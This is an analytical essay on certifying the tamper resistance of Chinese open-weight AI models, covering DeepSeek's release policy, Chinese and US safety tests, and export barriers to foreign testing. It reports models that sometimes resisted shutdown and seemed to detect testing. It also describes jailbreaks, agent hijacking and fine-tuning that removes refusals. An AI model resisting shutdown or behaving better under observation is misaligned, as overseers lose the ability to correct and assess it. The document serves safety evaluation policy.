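A certificate for open-weight models would achieve little if it left out China, whose developers publish many of the most capable ones. China has no member in the Network, and no Chinese body appears to certify tamper resistance. But Chinese developers have recently started to set conditions for releasing weights and to let outside groups test their models. As late as December 2025, DeepSeek published V3.2 with documents that mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

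### DeepSeek's rule for its own releases

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, including when it would withhold a model's weights. By the next day the document was gone from the company's website, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek States for the First Time When It Will Not Open-Source* (2026), which relied on copies that social media users had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or reconsidering the policy, so it is unclear whether the rules are in force.

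The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or important decision-makers, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it a level:

- **L1:** The model is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary assessment.
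- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier, meaning the most capable models of any kind. DeepSeek must analyse the risk further and meet extra conditions before publishing.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which it must record internally.

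TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assigns a level for each area separately, so a model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. The margin is the distance between the risk that remains after DeepSeek's precautions and a "red line", a level of risk the company must not cross. Guancha reports that the red lines follow a framework by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines, which depend on where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

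*DeepSeek Has Just Rewritten the Rules* (Cheng Qian, 2026) lists the extra conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply its precautions strictly and prefer those that still work after release. It must test the model without external filters and consider releasing it in stages. An internal ethics committee must approve the release. According to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Policy* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove dangerous abilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

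The levels depend on what other developers have already released. Suppose, on an invented scale for cyberattacks, that the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the frontier is at 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 would be L2. If another company then published the weights of a model scoring 65, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1 and no longer need the red-line analysis. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 would drop from L3 to L2 if a closed model reached 90. One careless release by another developer could therefore make DeepSeek's rule less strict, even though DeepSeek's own models had become no safer.

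Like other tests of marginal risk, this one needs a fixed limit alongside it. The red lines might provide one for L2 and L3 models, but L1 models don't undergo that analysis. Cheng also reports that the company would record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk.

### What DeepSeek would leave untested

DeepSeek would test every model it planned to publish with the filters that protect its website and API removed. This is sensible, but removing the filters leaves the weights unchanged, and the published accounts of the policy do not mention testing a fine-tuned copy.

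The difference could be large. Suppose a model without filters refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but answers 90 of the 100 after $200 of fine-tuning. DeepSeek's test would record a harm score of 0.05, while a certifier of tamper resistance would record 0.90.

DeepSeek evaluates what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available precautions reduce the risk enough. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy*, explains that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so. That distinction is useful for people who run the model as published, but it offers much less reassurance about malicious users, because a model's tendencies are the easiest thing to change by fine-tuning.

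Tests of ability are better evidence, provided the testers get past the model's refusals. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses will score zero on a test about them, even if it could have answered many of the questions correctly. DeepSeek could fine-tune its models before measuring their abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would have to do something similar to find out which of its precautions still work after release.

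No one outside the company would have to check the result either. The ethics committee would have at least seven members from DeepSeek's teams, including its management, safety, legal and product staff, and could invite outside experts if necessary. According to Cheng, DeepSeek would use each model card (a document published with a model to describe it) to confirm that it had followed the policy, summarise the test results and explain the decision to release. Readers would not necessarily see how large the safety margin was. Cheng says that measuring the margin is still an open problem, and Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

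### Other Chinese developers and their testers

Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced they will reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks, citing the danger of releasing such models with open weights. Some developers took DeepSeek's policy as a sign that the company might stop publishing weights altogether, but this is speculation, and the policy begins by reaffirming DeepSeek's commitment to open weights.

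How a developer reduces a model's abilities determines whether the reduction makes the model tamper-resistant. If Alibaba removed examples of malicious code from the training data, an attacker would have to teach the model much of what was missing. If Alibaba instead took a model that could already write malicious code and trained it not to, a short fine-tuning run might restore the ability. Guancha does not report which method either company uses.

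A developer can also keep its largest model private and publish smaller ones. On 4 December TechNode reported that Alibaba had openly released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which, judging by its name, has 35 billion parameters. The largest version of Qwen 3.8 is almost 70 times that size. If Alibaba kept its largest models private, only the smaller ones would need a certificate of tamper resistance, and only if they were capable enough to be dangerous.

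At least two private groups in China now test leading models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, a version it had released in August. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that the consultancy designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings.

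These are good protections, but Concordia would need more to act as a certifier. Its report came out about three months after the model, too late to prevent the release. Concordia also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, and it earns money from developers who can choose another tester next time. A Chinese or foreign public body could review Concordia's work, as certifiers review the work of laboratories under the Common Criteria.

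The assessment also did not endorse the model's tamper resistance. Concordia found substantial improvements since the April version, but warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could bypass the safeguards that produced them, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

The second group, Fangcun AI, began in January 2026 with support from two institutes at Tsinghua University, according to etnet's *DeepSeek's New Model Safer but Risks Remain* (2026). In October it ran 34 evaluations, five of which it developed itself, on several DeepSeek models. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, says Fangcun accepted no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Fangcun and Concordia both found that the newer DeepSeek models were safer overall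 but sometimes resisted being shut down.

Fangcun was more independent of DeepSeek than Concordia was, but it used the company's public API, so its results describe DeepSeek's service better than what an attacker could make from the downloaded weights. Fangcun also warned that the main model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in normal use, a certifier will underestimate its harm score.

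Other Chinese developers use outside testers too. Tencent had Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American company, review the risks of its Hy4 model, and Z.ai worked with Concordia in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Tencent's choice shows that a large Chinese developer will accept partly foreign testing, but it is unclear whether Alice saw the model before its release or received the weights.

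The Chinese state appears to do less of this testing. In 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with other countries' institutes, did not appear to be set up to test models. Export registration does not appear to involve testing either. China therefore has private testers and a government that could stop a release, but no known body that both tests models and can stop their release.

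### What American tests of DeepSeek measured

Foreign governments have also tested Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the Network, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. United Daily News' *US Government Report Finds Multiple Flaws and Risks in DeepSeek* gives the main results:

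| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for American reference models |
| AI agents obeying malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task | 12 times as likely for DeepSeek's most secure model as for American frontier models |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best |
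| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best |
| Agreement with Chinese government narratives | Up to 25.7%, for R1-0528 answering in Chinese |

The first two results concern safeguards, which CAISI tested with prompts and malicious instructions. The report's coverage does not describe any attempt to fine-tune the models. This matters most for the comparison with gpt-oss, the only open-weight model in the American group, because OpenAI had almost eliminated that model's refusals by fine-tuning it. A user who wanted protection from clever prompts might have good reason to prefer an American model, but a certifier testing for tamper resistance could find that DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss both failed.

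The last two results are unrelated to tamper resistance. Agreement with Beijing's narratives may matter to a newspaper that uses the model, and cost matters to any buyer. But if a certificate covered them as well as safety, a Chinese developer could fail because of its country's politics. Reporting political bias separately would inform buyers without affecting the safety verdict.

CAISI also gave Chinese developers reason to doubt its neutrality by calling their models "adversary AI" in its evaluation. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the evaluation helped ensure continued American leadership in AI and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted.

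The Chinese government has been suspicious of American safety warnings. In the autumn of 2026 it accused Anthropic of spreading alarm to push Chinese companies out of the AI race, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. That accusation concerned a private company, but it suggests how Beijing might respond if an American certifier refused to certify a Chinese model.

None of this shows that CAISI's measurements were wrong. Chinese testers can have the opposite motive. In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the company's findings did not mean it had found safety problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he hoped to draw attention to problems common to all large models. That may well be true, but Fangcun also hopes to work with Chinese developers, which gives it a reason to say so. Li also pointed out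 that open weights allow more outside scrutiny than closed systems do. Other laboratories can therefore repeat both groups' tests.

CAISI later tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas. It judged the model the most capable from China but about eight months behind the leading American ones, Jinju Hong reported for Digital Today. A certifier could use this result to decide whether V4 Pro was dangerous enough to need a demanding test. But a model's distance from the frontier does not show how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

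### Four routes for the next model

A future DeepSeek or Qwen model could undergo any of four kinds of testing before it reaches a foreign user's computer. They differ in who sees the evidence and whether a bad result can still prevent the release.

| Route | Could it stop the release? | Why would another state believe the result? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | Yes, if the company follows its own rules | It would have to trust the company |
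| A Chinese certifier tests it and other states recognise the certificate | Yes, if Chinese law or a contract makes the developer wait | It has reviewed the certifier and can repeat tests later |
| A foreign institute tests it before release | Yes, on the same condition | Its own institute, or a trusted partner, ran the tests |
| A foreign institute tests it after release | No | It can test the published files itself |

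Self-assessment is the easiest option to arrange, since DeepSeek has already designed most of it, but it gives other governments the least reason for confidence. They could ask DeepSeek to add fine-tuning attacks to its policy and publish the scores, which would give them something to check. The company would still decide how hard to attack its own model and whether to release it.

A recognised Chinese certifier could act just as early and would add an outside check. Other states might suspect it, like any home-state certifier, of favouring its own country's models, but they could check it without repeating every test. Suppose the certifier reports the results of 40 attacks, four of them falsely. Once the weights are public, a foreign institute chooses ten of the 40 at random and repeats them. The chance that it misses all four false results is:

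(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The institute would therefore have a 70% chance of catching at least one false result, or about 95% if it repeated 20 attacks. These figures assume that repeating an attack would clearly expose a false result. But scores vary between runs, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how large a difference counts. Spot checks would also miss a dangerous attack that the certifier had never tried.

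A mixed version of this route would not require China to join the Network. A Chinese laboratory could attack the model in China and send its methods and results to a certifier in, say, Singapore. Some Common Criteria work is already split this way, beginning in Shanghai and ending with a Spanish certificate. The certifier would need to inspect the laboratory and watch some of its work, but the weights could stay in China until release.

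If a foreign institute tested a model before release, other states would get the most direct evidence while they still had time to act. The developer would also have to give the institute the unreleased model, or at least some access to it.

Foreign testing after release needs no cooperation from the developer. It can warn buyers and show whether an earlier certificate deserved belief.

### Getting an unreleased model to a foreign tester

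No published ruling appears to settle whether a Chinese developer must register before sending weights abroad for a safety test. The analysis below is an inference from the wording of the Chinese rules, as law firms and journalists describe them.

Suppose Alibaba wants the UK's AI Security Institute to attack a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters a month before its release. Because registration covers the licensing of model weights for use abroad, Alibaba would probably have to register even if it let the institute use the weights only for testing. Registration may not take long, judging by how DeepSeek and MiniMax registered in October.

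The proposed licence could be a greater obstacle. It would be granted automatically for newly published weights but not for unpublished files sent to a foreign organisation, so Alibaba might find it easier to publish the model than to send it to a foreign safety institute first. The ministry could avoid this by extending automatic licensing to files sent for testing, provided the recipient agreed not to pass the weights on.

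Foreign testers could instead travel to China and work on Alibaba's computers. The draft mainly concerns technology that leaves China, so testing inside the country would probably avoid the licence. But the testers would want to take their findings home. A list of harm scores seems unlikely to count as restricted technology, while a fine-tuned copy of the model almost certainly would. Detailed logs could be harder to classify. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data, might also apply.

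The testers would also have reason to hesitate, because they would be running secret questions about weapons on a foreign company's machines, in a country whose government might read the questions. A visit would therefore be better suited to trying already published attacks than to running the most sensitive tests.

Another possibility is for the developer to run the attacks on the tester's instructions:

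1. Alibaba calculates the cryptographic hashes of the files it intends to publish and gives them to the institute.
2. The institute sends Alibaba the training examples and settings for each attack.
3. Alibaba fine-tunes the model and lets the institute question the altered versions through an API.
4. The institute calculates the harm scores and reports its verdict before release.
5. After release, the institute checks the hashes of the public files and repeats a few of the attacks.

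The weights would not leave China before publication, and the draft would not control access through an API. But the institute could not be sure during the test that Alibaba was attacking the right model, because a dishonest developer could answer from a safer one. The hashes would prevent it from quietly publishing different files, and the repeated attacks would probably expose the deception, but only after release. A Chinese laboratory such as Concordia could reduce this risk by watching Alibaba run the attacks.

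Because Zhipu is on the US Entity List, American testers may need a licence before they send it certain technology. It is unclear whether that would include attack software or detailed advice on fixing a safeguard. A government that wanted Chinese models tested would have to make sure its export controls allowed the testing.

### Why a developer might take part or refuse

Chinese developers already have many foreign users who do not ask for a certificate. In the week after its release on 17 October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model, according to Fangcun. This popularity suggests that many software developers care more about price and performance than about certification.

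Banks, hospitals and governments are likely to be harder to persuade. A certificate could help them justify choosing a Chinese model, and the companies that host it for them might want one in case they are later held liable for harm. A certificate could also help the developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek chose to pay Concordia and to give up any veto over the findings, which suggests that it sees some value in outside testing.

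A Chinese developer would gain much less from certification where governments exclude it regardless of test results, as the United States does in its civilian agencies. If the US government wants Chinese developers to submit to testing, it has to offer them something for passing, such as the right to compete for some public contracts.

Volunteering for testing can also bring bad publicity. Concordia found that V4 Pro had improved substantially, but foreign headlines focused on its resistance to being shut down. A rival that had not commissioned a test would have avoided those headlines. Governments could weaken this incentive to avoid testing by treating an untested model as a greater risk than one with known, limited faults.

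Secrecy is a weaker objection for weights that will soon be public than for those of a closed model. But early access could still reveal a developer's release date, unpublished design and training methods to a foreign government that supports its competitors. Testing the model with remote attacks would protect most of this information, but not if the certifier also insisted on seeing the training data.

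Political objections may be harder to meet. Beijing might accept foreign advice about a Chinese model but refuse to let a foreign institute veto its release. It would also have reason to object if the test penalised answers that Chinese content rules require. A test limited to whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks would avoid that conflict and address dangers that officials in both countries say they take seriously.

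Developers may also refuse because they expect to fail. Judging by the TamperBench results, a company that volunteered for a strict test of refusals would probably fail it. It would have a better chance with a test of dangerous skills, like the one gpt-oss passed after fine-tuning. A certifier that wanted Chinese developers to take part could start with that kind of test.

### What the United States would have to accept

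Chinese developers could reasonably ask for American models to meet the same conditions. If Alibaba had to wait 30 days before publishing a model, OpenAI would have to wait just as long before publishing the successor to gpt-oss. The two certifiers would use the same attacks, budget and threshold. If American agencies could not buy an uncertified Qwen model, they could not buy an uncertified model from OpenAI or Meta either.

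The United States would also have to give some credence to Chinese findings about American models. This would be easy to arrange after release, when Fangcun could download an American model just as CAISI downloads Chinese ones. Before release, American officials would almost certainly object to OpenAI sending its weights to Beijing, so they could hardly insist that Alibaba send its weights to Washington. The terms would be the same for both countries if testers attacked the models remotely or tested them in a third country that both trusted.

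Even if the rules were identical for both countries, requiring a certificate for open-weight releases would burden Chinese companies more, because most leading Chinese models have open weights while several of the leading American ones are closed. Open releases cannot be undone, which justifies treating them somewhat differently, but China would be more likely to accept this if closed American models had to pass a demanding test of their own, covering the whole service.

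The US and Chinese governments have taken at most a small step towards certifying Chinese releases. Before November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither government mentioned this in its statement after the summit, according to dnoticias.pt.

Sharing methods would not require either country to reveal an unreleased model. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each attack the same two public models, one from each country, and then exchange scores. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

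| Tester | Harm score of the Chinese model | Harm score of the American model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Chinese laboratory | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Each tester is harsher on the other country's model, and the gap between the two differences is 0.10. If CAISI simply attacked harder than the Chinese laboratory, it would tend to record higher scores for both models. One pair of models would be weak evidence, because scores vary from run to run and a laboratory may be better at attacking models in its own language. If the gap stayed well above zero across 20 pairs, each government would have grounds to ask for the other's code and logs before relying on a certificate.
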